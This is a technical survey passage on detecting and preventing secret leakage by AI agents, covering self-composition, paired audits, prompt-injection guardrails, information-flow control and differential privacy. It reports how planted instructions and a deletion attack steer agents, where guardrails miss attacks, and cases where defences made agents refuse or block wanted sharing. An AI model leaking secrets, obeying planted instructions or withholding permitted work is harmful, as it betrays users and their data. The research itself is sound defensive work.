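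Other collections have a similar bias. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions, and rates each for how far the agent exceeded its task and how much it concealed. A case can enter the list only if someone can point to such a step. OpenAI has described a method that looks for misbehaviour in users' reactions during a conversation, including reactions they aren't aware of. This may uncover many unhelpful answers, but it is less likely to uncover unequal ones, because a user who gets a reasonable but worse answer hasn't seen the better answer someone else would have got.

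Some cases may also never be published. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* sets out which cases the company will disclose, but the framework is voluntary, and Forlini notes that OpenAI can still withhold some cases.

When researchers compare runs, they easily find problems that no single run shows. In the hiring audit, ten of the 14 models showed a statistically significant racial gap, and eight still did after correction for multiple tests. These were one-word decisions about invented applicants, so the audit doesn't show how many real people have lost an interview this way. Complaints about real decisions have reached the courts. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software nearly all of the 500 largest American companies use, must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black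 applicants, women and older workers.

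## How are runs compared, and what does it cost?

The hiring audit covered 24,024 pairs of applications for each model, but testing cannot cover every application. For ordinary programs, a method called self-composition can cover every input at once. It turns a requirement on two runs of a program into a requirement on one run of a larger program.

### Two copies of one program

Take the earlier example of a program that copies a secret into a public variable by way of a temporary one, temp. Self-composition finds the leak, which a monitor of single runs missed, in four steps:

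1. Make two copies of the program and rename the variables so that the copies share nothing. One copy uses secret₁, temp₁ and public₁, and the other uses secret₂, temp₂ and public₂.
2. Give both copies the same low inputs, but let the two secrets take any values.
3. Run both copies, either one after the other or in step.
4. Check that public₁ = public₂ at the end.

One run of the doubled program contains two runs of the original, so the check in step 4 is an ordinary safety property. A tool that searches for a violation will find secret₁ = 0 and secret₂ = 1, which make public₁ end as 0 and public₂ as 1. If a tool proves that a doubled program has no violation, the original program's final output doesn't depend on the secret.

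Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk described self-composition in 2004, and Terauchi and Aiken developed it further in 2005. Adding an assumption in step 2, for example that the two secrets are both odd or both even, allows some declassification.

Pandey and colleagues used self-composition to find the calendar leak. They put two copies of a simplified scheduling assistant side by side and used a constraint solver to find a pair of runs with the same task and free slots but different offers. The solver returned the pair compared earlier.

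Clarkson and Schneider prove that the method works for every k-safety requirement. Write Tᵏ for the set of all ways to place k traces of the system T side by side. For every k-safety hyperproperty K there is a safety property P such that

T ⊨ K if and only if Tᵏ ⊨ P.

P forbids every row of k traces that begins with a proof that K is violated. If T violates K, then k or fewer of its traces are enough to prove it, and some row contains them all and so breaks P. Conversely, if a row breaks P, its traces prove that T violates K, because they all come from T.

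For hardware, Finkbeiner describes a tool that compares runs by building k copies of a circuit and adding another circuit that detects violations. The work grows quickly with k. A system with 1,000 states has up to a million combinations of states in two copies and a billion in three. Checking that a program leaks at most 10 bits would require 1,025 copies.

### A formula read aloud

Checking tools need the requirement in a precise language. Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, introduced one called HyperLTL. Older logics of this kind describe one run at a time, whereas HyperLTL gives each run a name so that a formula can compare several. Beutner and Finkbeiner (2025), in *On Hyperproperty Verification, Quantifier Alternations, and Games under Partial Information*, give this example for a system with a public input l and a public output o:

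∀π₁. ∀π₂. □(l[π₁] ↔ l[π₂]) → □(o[π₁] ↔ o[π₂])

Here l[π₁] is the value of l in the run π₁. The formula reads as follows:

| Symbols | In words |
|---|---|
| ∀π₁. ∀π₂. | For any two runs π₁ and π₂: |
| □(l[π₁] ↔ l[π₂]) | if the public input is the same in both at every step, |
| → □(o[π₁] ↔ o[π₂]) | then the public output is the same in both at every step. |

The secret doesn't appear in the formula, because the requirement must hold whatever the secret is. To allow declassification in a system that may reveal whether a password is correct, Clarkson and colleagues add the condition that two runs are compared only if the password is correct in both or wrong in both.

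HyperLTL can also express generalized noninterference, which requires that for any two runs there is a third that combines the secret inputs of one with the public behaviour of the other. This is much harder to check than a formula that contains only "for all", for which self-composition is enough. In the worst case, each switch between "for all" and "there is" exponentially increases the computation needed.

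Another method takes less computation and treats the check as a game. For the requirement that every run has a matching run, one player builds a run step by step and tries to make it unmatchable. The other player answers each step with a step of a second run. If the second player has a strategy that always wins, the requirement holds. The requirement can also hold when no such strategy exists, because the second player has to choose each step without knowing how the first run will continue. Beutner and Finkbeiner extend the game to formulas with any number of switches by limiting which of the other runs each player can see.

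All these methods need a description of the system that a tool can analyse completely. An AI agent's operator may have one for the software around the model, such as the code that grants permissions. But nobody has a description of a large language model that is simple enough to check.

### Watching runs as they happen

A monitor can compare the runs a system actually produces, without a full description of the system. Finkbeiner distinguishes parallel from sequential monitoring. In parallel monitoring, a fixed number of runs happen at the same time, and the monitor compares them step by step. In sequential monitoring, runs arrive one after another, as an agent's sessions do, and the monitor compares each new run with the ones it has stored.

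When a requirement applies to pairs of runs, 1,000 stored runs make 499,500 pairs to compare, and the next run adds 1,000 more. Tools reduce this work by storing shared beginnings only once and skipping redundant comparisons. For an agent, the monitor could also group runs by task and permitted information, since the purpose condition only applies to runs that match on both.

In an example from Stucki and colleagues, an event must occur at the same steps in every run. If it occurs at steps 1 and 4 in one run and at steps 1, 2 and 5 in another, such a monitor can report a violation. However many runs match, it can't confirm that the requirement holds, because the next run may be different.

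Now suppose instead that for every run there must be a different run with the event at the same steps. The monitor can't refute this requirement either, because a missing partner may still turn up. Stucki and colleagues prove that this problem affects a large class of requirements of the form "every run has a matching run", where two runs match if they fit together at every step. Observed runs can never settle such a requirement exactly when two conditions hold:

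- A run doesn't always match itself. Otherwise the requirement would be trivially true, since every run would have a match.
- Every possible step has some possible match. Otherwise a single run with an unmatchable step would refute the requirement.

To reach further conclusions, a monitor needs information about what else the system could do, which can come from analysing the code or from constructed runs. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa, 2025) gives the example of a system that may start in a secret or a public state. The requirement is that every run must look, from outside, like some run that started in a public state. Observed runs alone can't show that the system violates this requirement.

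A monitor can still detect some violations if a program can generate a set that contains every run with a public start, even if the set also includes runs that the real system can't produce. An observed run that matches nothing in this set has no match in the real system either, so the monitor can report a violation. A match doesn't rule out a violation, because the matching run may be one that the real system can't produce.

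This would be hard to use with a language model. Showing that the scheduling assistant never offers ten when there is an interview would require a set of everything it might do in that situation. A language model could produce almost any reply with some small probability, so a set certain to be complete would probably include an offer of ten, and the monitor would never raise an alarm.

### How to audit an agent in pairs

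For an agent, the practical counterpart of self-composition is a paired audit, in which a tester runs the agent on inputs that differ only in the secret:

1. Fix the task and everything else that the agent may use. For the scheduling assistant, this includes which slots are free.
2. Choose at least two values of the secret, such as an ordinary meeting and a confidential interview, and prepare a version of the calendar for each.
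3. Decide which features of the output count.
4. Run each version many times, always from a fresh start. Alternate between the versions, so that a change in the model or its surroundings affects both equally.
5. Test whether the features differ between the versions by more than chance would explain.

Self-composition can cover all secrets, while an audit covers only those the tester tried. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, which form about 50 million pairs, so an audit that compares two PINs could easily miss a leak that affects others.

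Step 3 is difficult because a secret can influence output in unexpected ways. Clarkson and colleagues describe a program that counts down from a secret number to zero and prints nothing, so its output never depends on the secret. But anyone who can time the program can estimate the number. Similarly, an audit that compares only the slots an assistant offers would miss that the assistant takes longer to reply when there is an interview.

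Testing more features raises the chance of a false alarm. If a tester checks 20 independent features and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm for each, the chance of at least one is 64%. The tester should therefore choose the features before seeing the results, or apply a stricter standard to each one.

### Telling 52% from 48%

The number of runs depends mostly on how large a difference the tester wants to detect. Suppose the assistant offers eleven in a share p₁ of runs with an interview and p₂ of runs with an ordinary meeting. The tester suspects that p₁ is larger, and accepts a 5% chance of reporting a leak that isn't there and a 5% chance of missing one of this size. Each version then needs about

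n = (1.645 + 1.645)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

runs. Each 1.645 comes from the normal distribution and corresponds to one of the 5% risks. The part in square brackets measures how much the results vary by chance.

For 52% and 48%, the bracket is 0.4992 and the squared difference is 0.0016, so

n = 10.82 × 0.4992 / 0.0016 ≈ 3,400.

| Offers eleven with an interview | Offers eleven with an ordinary meeting | Runs per version |
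|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 29 |
| 60% | 40% | 130 |
| 55% | 45% | 536 |
| 52% | 48% | 3,377 |
| 51% | 49% | 13,523 |

If the tester doesn't know in which direction the secret might push the offers, the 52% case takes about 4,050 runs per version.

A leak this small is also hard to exploit. A colleague who knew both percentages would still need about 1,700 offers, all made with the same secret, to identify that secret with a 5% risk of error each way. A calendar entry will never lead to that many offers. But a small difference can matter a great deal when the feature is an applicant's race rather than a secret, because the harm falls on many people and doesn't depend on anyone inferring race from the results.

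The time and tokens an audit needs depend on the task. The example run in OpenAI's documentation took 97 seconds and 252,468 tokens. At that rate, two versions with 3,377 runs each would use about 1.7 billion tokens and take more than a week if run one after another. Gao and colleagues could collect 48,048 hiring decisions per model because each was a single one-word reply.

A tester can save money by changing the secret in the agent's log, restarting the agent just before the decision being tested, and sampling only the next step. This method doesn't detect any earlier effect of the secret, such as on which files the agent opened.

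### Eighty episodes with Claude Sonnet 4.6

Pandey and colleagues ran a preregistered, paired audit of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the scheduling task. They kept the free slots the same and alternated between two hidden reasons for the busy slot. They also required that the model share its availability in most episodes, because an agent that refuses to answer would seem to pass the audit without being tested.

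In 80 episodes, they found no leak. They calculate that the true rate of violations is at most 3.7% per episode, with 95% confidence. The bound is the rate r at which 80 clean episodes in a row would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − r)⁸⁰ = 0.05, so r ≈ 3.7%.

The model also behaved correctly in all ten episodes with a planted instruction to forward data and in all ten with a narrow permission to share data. Ten episodes without a failure only show that the failure rate in each test is below about 26%.

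The 3.7% figure needs careful interpretation because a relational leak is a difference between groups of runs, not an event in one episode. If the model would depart from its usual offer only when there is an interview, and half of the 80 episodes had one, only 40 episodes could have shown the leak. The bound for those would be about 7%. The audit also tested only one kind of task with one pair of reasons.

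The first analysis had reported a leak. The difference was statistically significant and appeared again with other random seeds. But when the researchers read the outputs, they found that the model had offered the same slots in both versions. Their software had been counting a word, and only the phrasing around it differed. More runs would have made the false result look more certain, because the problem was the choice of feature.

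The researchers concluded that the model doesn't leak, because the purpose condition for this task ignores such differences in wording. That is reasonable for a scheduling assistant, but Fairoze and colleagues recovered secrets from differences in wording that no reader would notice. If the phrasing did vary with the hidden reason, a determined observer might learn something from it, and this audit would not count that as a leak.

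### Measuring leaks by sampling

A paired audit tests whether one difference exists. *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (Ahmadian and Torfah, 2026) presents a method for more complicated questions, such as how likely an attacker's best guess is to be right. Its logic replaces "for all" and "there is" with averages, maximums and minimums over runs. The method requires running the system but not inspecting its internals.

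For a simple average, a formula known as Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of runs in advance. If each run produces a value between a and b, then

N ≥ (b − a)² ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

runs are enough to estimate the average to within ε, with a probability of at most δ of being further off. For a share between 0 and 1, an error of 0.02 and a 5% risk, N is 4,612. This is the same order of magnitude as the audit above, and it needs no assumption about how the values vary.

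Combining an average with a maximum takes far more computation. In one test, users chose passwords made of a word, a digit and a symbol, with common ones chosen more often. The tool had to find the guess most likely to succeed, so it had to estimate a separate average for each guess it tried. It also had to set a stricter error limit for each estimate to keep the combined error within the overall limit.

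| Test | Runs | Estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess among 10,000 passwords | 17 million | 18.8% | 18.5% |
| Best guess among a trillion passwords | 37 million | 5.2% | 5.0% |
| Power leakage of a chip with a 4-bit register | 0.6 million | 7.22 mV | 7 mV |
| Power leakage of a chip with a 16-bit register | 341 million | 21.23 mV | 22 mV |

The estimates are good, and the number of runs needed hardly depends on the number of passwords. The simulated login system could complete 17 million runs in 142 seconds. An agent that needs 97 seconds per run would take about 52 years to complete as many, so testers of agents will have to ask simpler questions or run many copies at once.

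Sampling can also miss rare violations. When Ahmadian and Torfah compared their tool with an exact checker, it sometimes approved a system in which the exact checker had found a violation. Their guarantee allows this for events with a probability below ε. An agent that leaks only in response to one unusual phrase could therefore pass such an audit. If the phrase appeared in one of every 10,000 runs, a tester would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

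### Guardrails that run the agent again

An audit happens before or after an agent is used. Guardrails such as MELON, by Zhu and colleagues, compare runs while the agent works, to catch planted instructions. MELON does this through masked re-execution:

1. Before the agent carries out a tool call, MELON gives a second run of the agent everything that the first has retrieved so far.
2. In place of the user's request, the second run gets a neutral one, which is to summarise the material and follow any instructions in it.
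3. MELON records the tool calls that this masked run proposes. It keeps those from earlier steps too, because the masked run may turn to an attacker's instructions sooner than the real one.
4. If the real call closely resembles a recorded one, MELON stops the agent.

MELON raises an alarm when the output stays the same even though the user's request is gone. This is the reverse of a noninterference audit for secrets, which raises an alarm when a change in the input changes the output.

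Zhu and colleagues tested MELON on 97 tasks and 629 combinations of a task and an attack. With GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, attacks succeeded in 16.1% of cases without a defence and 0.24% with MELON. MELON also lowered the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 80.4% to 68.0%. When MELON was combined with repeating the user's request in the prompt, that share was 76.3% and 0.32% of attacks succeeded. MELON roughly doubles the number of model calls.

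MELON raised false alarms on nine of the 97 harmless tasks. In all nine, the user had asked the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. The researchers argue that these were real security risks. They may be right, but MELON still stopped work that the user wanted done.

MELON's results also depend on which features it compares. Comparing the agent's full responses instead of only its tool calls raised the strongest attack's success rate from 0.95% to 17.3%, because the accompanying text differed between the runs even when the harmful call was the same. But comparing only tool calls misses attacks that work through the agent's text reply, for example by persuading the user to buy something expensive. These made up 73% of the 66 attacks that got past MELON on three models.

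Later systems change other parts of the input. AttriGuard, by He and colleagues, weakens instructions in the retrieved data and replays each decision with the agent's real earlier actions in place, so the two runs can't diverge. *AgentSentry* (2026) describes a guardrail that compares up to four versions of the input, pairing the original or masked user request with the original or cleaned retrieved content. *CausalArmor* (2026) describes a guardrail that removes each part of the input in turn, measures how much the model's output probabilities change, and turns on its defence only when untrusted material seems to have overridden the user's request.

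These four systems are exceptions to the pattern Pandey and colleagues found in their survey, but they check for planted instructions, not for secrets that influence what the agent discloses. If an instruction hidden in the calendar made the assistant offer eleven, AttriGuard might catch it, provided it treats offers of ten and eleven as different calls. But if the assistant breaks ties differently when it sees the word "interview", weakening instructions leaves that word in place, so both runs offer eleven and AttriGuard raises no alarm.

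### Emails, changing websites and unknown secrets

A guardrail could run the assistant again with a different secret and compare the offers before each proposal goes out. But two runs can differ by chance, so the guardrail would either raise false alarms or have to run both versions many times while the user waits. An offline audit avoids the wait, but it finds a leak only after it has happened, so it can only help prevent later ones.

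Repeated runs are also dangerous if the tools have real effects, because the agent could send 3,400 meeting proposals or pay an invoice twice. A tester can let the agent propose actions without carrying them out, which is enough if only the next action matters. *AgentSentry* replays runs with stored tool results and blocks side effects. But if changing the secret leads the agent to open a different file or search for something else, no stored result exists, and the tester has to supply one or stop the run there.

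A simulated environment solves this, but someone has to build it. It may also change the result if the agent notices signs of a test. A mistake in the setup can leave the agent connected to real systems, as happened in Anthropic's security exercises.

Some environments can't be replayed. A website changes its prices, a calendar fills up, or a colleague who answered the first email remembers it when the second arrives. Choosing at random which version runs next keeps such changes from systematically favouring one version, but they still add noise, so the comparison needs more runs. Random ordering doesn't help if one run directly affects the next, as with the colleague who remembers the first email.

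Knowing what to change may be the hardest requirement. A tester can replace one PIN with another, but an interview in the calendar may also appear in the attendees' names, a confirmation email and the agent's notes from last week. If the tester changes only the calendar entry, the agent can still learn about the interview from the email, and the two versions may give the same result even though the agent leaks. If the tester changes too much, a difference in the offers may come from something the agent was allowed to use.

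Some secrets aren't written down anywhere but can be inferred. In the study by Yang and colleagues, an agent could work out that its user was going to counselling only by combining several sessions. An auditor can't vary such a fact until someone realises that the agent could infer it. Facts that a model learned in training are even harder to vary, because creating a version of the model that never learned them could require retraining.

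## Can leakage be prevented without comparing runs?

Operators can design an agent so that a secret has little or no influence on what outsiders see, whereas an audit only finds leaks that already exist. Taint tracking labels secret data and stops labelled data from leaving. Secure multi-execution produces public outputs in a separate run that never receives the secret. Differential privacy uses randomness to limit how much any output reveals.

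Taint tracking still checks one run at a time, so the theorem that any such check must raise false alarms or miss leaks applies to it. Secure multi-execution and differential privacy avoid this limit because they change how the agent produces its output, but they have other drawbacks.

### Following a label through an agent's tool calls

Taint tracking replaces the requirement about pairs of runs with the rule that no labelled value may reach a public output. This rule applies to each run separately and is a safety property, so a guard can enforce it while the agent works.

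Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a system called FIDES that does this. Its labels can simply be high and low, or they can list who may read the data. If the agent combines two pieces of data, only people on both lists may read the result. Suppose Ana's assistant is preparing an agenda for her colleague Ben:

| Step | Action | Who may read the result |
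|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads Ana's calendar, which includes a confidential interview | Ana |
| 2 | Writes a summary of her day | Ana |
| 3 | Saves the summary to a file | Ana |
| 4 | Opens the team's agenda | Ana, Ben and Carla |
| 5 | Adds the summary to the agenda | Ana |
| 6 | Tries to send the new agenda to Ben | Blocked, because Ben isn't on the list |

Paraphrasing the entry wouldn't get it past step 6, because the guard doesn't search for the word "interview". But the guard would also block a summary that said only "busy until ten". Nobody can see which parts of its input a language model used, so FIDES gives everything the model writes the combined label of everything in its context. After the model has read one confidential document, everything it writes afterward carries that document's restrictions.

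FIDES softens this by keeping restricted data out of the model's context. It stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can then call a tool to send the contents to Ana's partner without reading them itself. If the model needs information about the contents, it can query a quarantined model, which has no access to tools. FIDES can limit the reply to yes or no and record this limit in the label, so a policy can accept the reply where it would block free text.

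But 14 such answers are enough to identify a four-digit PIN, so a policy that accepts them also has to limit their number.

### An action that copies nothing

Taint tracking has more trouble with implicit flows, where information escapes through which action the agent chooses. Suppose an agent follows this plan:

- If the nine o'clock entry is an interview, send Ben the word "eleven".
- Otherwise, send Ben the word "ten".

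Both words come from the plan, not the calendar, so a tracker that follows only copied data labels neither as secret. Ben can still work out why the slot is busy from the word he receives.

FIDES guarantees a property called explicit secrecy, which permits this. To state it, take one run and let g be the combined effect of its steps on the stored data. Then for any two versions d and d′ of the data,

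if d =L d′, then g(d) =L g(d′),

where =L again means that a low observer can't tell the two apart.

Both sides apply the same steps, g. In a run with an interview, those steps put "eleven" in Ben's inbox. Applied to a calendar with an ordinary meeting, they still put "eleven" there, so the run satisfies explicit secrecy. The agent violates noninterference, however, because it would actually have sent "ten" with the other calendar. If the steps had copied the reason into the message, the two results would differ and the run would fail explicit secrecy too.

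Costa and colleagues acknowledge that someone who sees the order of an agent's tool calls may learn something from its decisions. They chose the weaker guarantee because they consider full noninterference "too restrictive" for agents. To enforce it, the guard would have to forbid every call that might have a public effect after any tool call that might read secret data, a rule of the same form as the one against writing to the network after reading a file. For example, an assistant that had read a confidential calendar could never propose a meeting.

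### Leaking by leaving things alone

Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, turned an implicit flow into an attack. The attacker gives an agent a shared page that mixes true and false entries about someone's health, and asks it to delete the entries that don't match its records. The agent writes nothing confidential, but the attacker can tell which entries are true from the ones left on the page.

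The researchers tried this on 105 scenarios, three times each. They also rewrote the scenarios as harmless requests, to see how much useful work each defence allowed:

| Defence | Secret items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to check for consent | 54.7% | 75.9% |
| Stricter instructions, written as a step-by-step procedure | 75.6% | 44.7% |
| Instructions to reason about privacy before acting | 67.7% | 56.8% |
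| A language model that filters outgoing messages | 54.2% | 25.1% |
| FlowSeal | 2.3% | 72.4% |

FlowSeal, the researchers' own defence, combines taint tracking with a second model. Code outside the agent records which protected files the agent has read. Before the agent writes to anyone who lacks permission to see those files, the second model compares them with the proposed output and labels the output "safe" or "blocked". An attacker can't get the agent to skip this check, because the agent doesn't control when it runs.

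Shim and colleagues prove that protected information can reach an unauthorised person only if the second model wrongly answers "safe". To see how much depends on that model, they replaced it with a rule that always blocks. With this rule, leakage stayed near 1% in a different attack, but the agent completed none of the harmless tasks. All the recipients lacked permission, and the simulated owners of the data ignored requests for permission. With a rule that always allows, the agent completed 79.4% of tasks and leaked 24.9% of the secret items.

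The second model can catch the deletion attack by matching the remaining entries with the protected records. An offer of eleven o'clock would be much harder to catch because it matches nothing in the calendar.

FlowSeal already makes the agent cautious about sharing. When the owner was willing to give permission, the agent using FlowSeal shared the requested records in only 32.7% of cases, compared with at least 61% under the other defences in that test. It often didn't ask for permission.

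### Writing the plan before reading the data

Another way to limit implicit flows is to make the agent decide what to do before it reads anything secret. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that splits the work between two models. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a program for the task. A quarantined model reads emails, files and web pages, but can't call tools. CaMeL runs the program and records where each value came from and who may receive it. Before each tool call, it checks these records against a policy.

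The privileged model never reads the calendar, so the program it writes can't depend on why Ana is busy. But the program can contain conditions, and secret data can determine which branch runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes attackers who use the same mechanism, planting false data to steer a program into the wrong branch.

CaMeL is designed to track this kind of influence but misses some of it. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), a variable can keep an unrestricted label when its value depends on an instruction in a branch the program didn't take. The earlier program with the variables `public` and `temp` leaked this way.

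*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) avoids this problem by checking the whole plan before any tool runs. It is designed for agents that keep results from one request to the next. Its planner writes each plan in a small language with six kinds of steps, so a program can work out everything that might influence each step. If a plan branches on a secret, SPA labels every action in both branches as secret, even one that sends a fixed word. It would therefore reject the plan that sends Ben "eleven" or "ten". It would also reject a plan that sends "ten" in both branches, although that plan leaks nothing.

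SPA stores each result with its label and shows the planner only a description of the result. If an agent saves a confidential invoice on Monday and needs it on Tuesday, the planner can refer to the invoice without reading it, and the restrictions still apply. SPA also never lets the planner revise a rejected or failed plan, because each failure could reveal something about the data. Some information can still leak because SPA stops when a tool fails or returns data in the wrong format. If a secret determines whether SPA stops, an outsider could learn something about the secret by noticing that an expected message didn't arrive.

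### How many tasks the agents still complete

Most of these systems' developers tested them on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and messaging environments. Attackers plant instructions in the data that the agent reads. The first two rows of the table are averages over the four environments:

| System and model | Tasks completed without checks | Tasks completed with checks | Successful attacks with checks |
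|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent with labels, GPT-4o | 84% | 42% | None |
| FIDES, GPT-4o | 61% | 50% | None |
| SPA, single requests, GPT-5.4 nano | 53.0% | 29.0% | None |
| SPA, linked requests, GPT-5.4 nano | 62.5% | 35.3% | 0.2% |

The FIDES and SPA rows aren't directly comparable because the models differ. For FIDES, Costa and colleagues counted 21 successful attacks without checks, compared with 152 on the ordinary agent. They excluded a few that the benchmark had scored wrongly.

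SPA's results suggest that most of its protection comes from planning first. Even without checks on information flow, only 0.4% of 949 attacks succeeded. The checks stopped the remaining attacks but nearly halved the number of tasks completed. In the test with linked requests, at least two attacks recorded as successful had actually failed because SPA rejected the plan. Girrens and Wang also caution that the benchmark's attacks hardly test whether stored malicious data can cause harm later.

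*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of tasks it completed in the banking environment. The paper presents a programming language for agents that labels every value, with a computer-checked proof of noninterference. An agent written in this language completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did without its checks, and attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs.

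Preventing leakage may limit an agent less if the agent knows the rules. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, added explanations of the labels and policies to FIDES so that the agent could plan around them. With OpenAI's older o3-mini model, this agent completed 59.1% of tasks without any human approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an agent that had to ask before every consequential action. Kolluri and colleagues argue that the agent that had to ask is a fairer baseline than an unprotected one, because operators who worry about security wouldn't let an unprotected agent act freely.

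These figures are weak evidence of how well the systems keep secrets. Most of the plans rejected in SPA used untrusted data in an action that required trusted data. The rule they broke guards against planted instructions. The policies that Kolluri and colleagues took from FIDES even let an agent send out confidential data if no untrusted text influenced the decision, on the assumption that the user wanted this. Those policies would let the scheduling assistant send its offer if it read only trusted calendar entries, even if the word "interview" changed how it broke ties.

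### Running the program once for each secrecy level

Devriese and Piessens introduced secure multi-execution for ordinary programs in 2010. It doesn't track what influences what. With two secrecy levels, it works like this:

1. Run a low copy of the program with the real low inputs, but with a fixed dummy value in place of each secret.
2. Run a high copy with all the real inputs.
3. Take the public outputs only from the low copy, and discard any that the high copy produces.
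4. Take the secret outputs only from the high copy, and discard any that the low copy produces.

Write out(l, h) for the public output of the original program when its low input is l and its secret is h. Under secure multi-execution, outsiders see

out(l, dummy).

The secret h doesn't appear in this expression, so two runs with the same low input have the same public output. Noninterference therefore holds by construction for any program, without anyone inspecting its code. If the program makes random choices, the low copy makes them without the secret, so the secret can't change the probability of any public output either.

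When the program that copies a secret bit into a public variable is run this way with a dummy value of 0, its low copy always sets the variable to 0, so outsiders see 0 even when the secret is 1. The program still contains the instructions that leak, but in the low copy they can leak only the dummy.

A program that already satisfies noninterference keeps working as before. Its public output is the same for every secret, including the dummy, so out(l, dummy) = out(l, h). Taint tracking doesn't guarantee this and often blocks such programs.

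A program that needs the secret to produce its public output does behave differently, without any warning. A login page whose low copy compares each guess with a dummy password would reject the right password. The operator then has to use declassification to tell the low copy only whether the guess is correct.

The method also takes more computing time, because each secrecy level needs its own run. An assistant that writes to a colleague, a manager and a clinic, each of whom is allowed to know different things, must write three drafts, each from a different set of data.

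### Drafting from the permitted data alone

Pandey and colleagues suggest the same approach for agents, which is to write each disclosure using only what its purpose permits. For Ana's assistant, it could work as follows:

1. A short program reduces the calendar to a list of free and busy slots.
2. A model that sees only this list and Ben's request writes the proposal.
3. The system sends the proposal to Ben.
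4. A separate run with the full calendar answers Ana's own questions. It receives a copy of the proposal, so that it doesn't tell her something different.

The reason for the busy slot can't influence the offer, because the model in step 2 never receives it. The model may still break ties in an odd way or choose at random, but the presence of an interview can't change how it does so.

Besides requiring an extra run, this method loses whatever help the hidden data would have provided. Suppose the interview is on the other side of town. An assistant with that information might offer eleven, so that Ana has time to get back, while the drafting model might offer ten. If every slot is taken, the drafting model can't use the fact that the three o'clock entry is a haircut Ana would happily move. Ana could block ten o'clock herself or mark the haircut as movable, but the drafting model would then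 use that information, and Ben might learn something from it.

Preventing leakage depends on how step 1 is done. If a language model that had read the whole calendar wrote the list, it could encode a secret in it. A week of 40 slots, each free or busy, can hold 40 bits, about three times as many as a four-digit PIN needs. An ordinary program that copies only start and end times avoids this.

Such a program is much harder to write for an email. In the experiment by Fairoze and colleagues with 15 memories about one person, only some of the memories were relevant to each email, and no simple rule separates them from the rest. If a model chooses the relevant memories after reading all of them, its choice may depend on the ones it leaves out.

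### Limiting how much a secret changes the odds

Removing a secret entirely isn't always acceptable, because some tasks go better if the agent can make a little use of it. Differential privacy allows this but limits how much the secret can affect any output. Let M be an agent, and let x and x′ be two contexts that differ in one secret. M satisfies differential privacy with parameter ε if, for every such pair and every set S of outputs,

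P(M(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(x′) ∈ S).

So changing the secret can multiply the probability of an output by at most e^ε. Like noninterference, this is a relation between runs, so nobody can check it from a single output. But a designer can build a mechanism that provably satisfies it, and then the operator doesn't need to test for it.

The table shows what this means for an observer who at first thinks an interview and an ordinary meeting are equally likely:

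| ε | Largest likelihood ratio | Most confident the observer can become |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 1.105 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% |

With ε = 0, the output has the same probabilities whatever the secret is, which is probabilistic noninterference. With ε = 0.1, the assistant could offer eleven in 52.5% of runs with an interview and 47.5% of runs with an ordinary meeting, since 52.5/47.5 is about 1.105, or e^0.1. The assistant would be using the reason, but so rarely that Ana would hardly benefit.

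The limits add up over repeated outputs. If each of 50 offers satisfies ε = 0.1 and the agent makes its random choices independently, the likelihood ratios multiply:

(e^0.1)⁵⁰ = e⁵ ≈ 148.

So 50 offers that each reveal almost nothing could together make an observer 99.3% sure. In this worst case, all 50 offers point the same way, which has a chance of about one in 100 trillion for the assistant in the example. On average, 2.5 more of its 50 offers would point toward the truth than away from it, for a ratio of about 1.3. But the guarantee has to cover the worst case, so operators treat ε as a budget and stop answering when the agent has used it up.

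Language models can use up a privacy budget quickly because every token is an output. If each token uses ε = 0.1, a 200-token email reaches ε = 20, which allows a likelihood ratio of about 485 million. Keeping the whole email at ε = 0.1 would limit each token to ε = 0.0005.

The limit also depends on what counts as one secret. If the guarantee covers one document at a time, and the interview appears in the calendar, an email and the agent's notes, the limit for the interview is three times as high.

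### Differential privacy for text in a model's context

Researchers have started to apply this guarantee to what a model reads while it works. *DP-Fusion* (Thareja, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) limits how much a chosen set of tokens in the context can influence the output. Setting ε to 0 hides those tokens completely, while higher values allow better text.

The general idea of blending two predictions shows how such a limit can work:

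1. Calculate the probabilities of the next token without the secret.
2. Calculate them again with the secret.
3. Mix the two, using as much of the second as the limit allows.

Suppose a model would offer eleven 50% of the time without knowing why Ana is busy, and 90% if it knew about the interview. If ε = 0.1 limits how far each probability may move from its starting value, the mix can contain about 12% of the second prediction. The assistant then offers eleven about 55% of the time. Another secret could move the probability equally far in the opposite direction, so the limit between two secrets is 0.2.

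When ε = 0, the mix contains only the prediction made without the secret, which is the same as drafting from permitted data. When ε is higher, the system compares two predictions for every token, so the comparison is part of generating the text. This requires access to the model's output probabilities and about twice as much computation.

Thareja and colleagues report that their method produced text with a perplexity six times lower than related methods. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so a lower value usually means more fluent writing. It doesn't measure whether an agent could still do its job. *InvisibleInk* (2025), which aims at the same kind of guarantee for long texts, describes earlier methods as requiring too much computation to use at scale with large models.

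### The number missing from the list

The leak that Fairoze and colleagues found is a hard test for all of these methods. Models that had to protect a number, such as 42, gave it away by avoiding it, and instructions didn't help because following them caused the leak.

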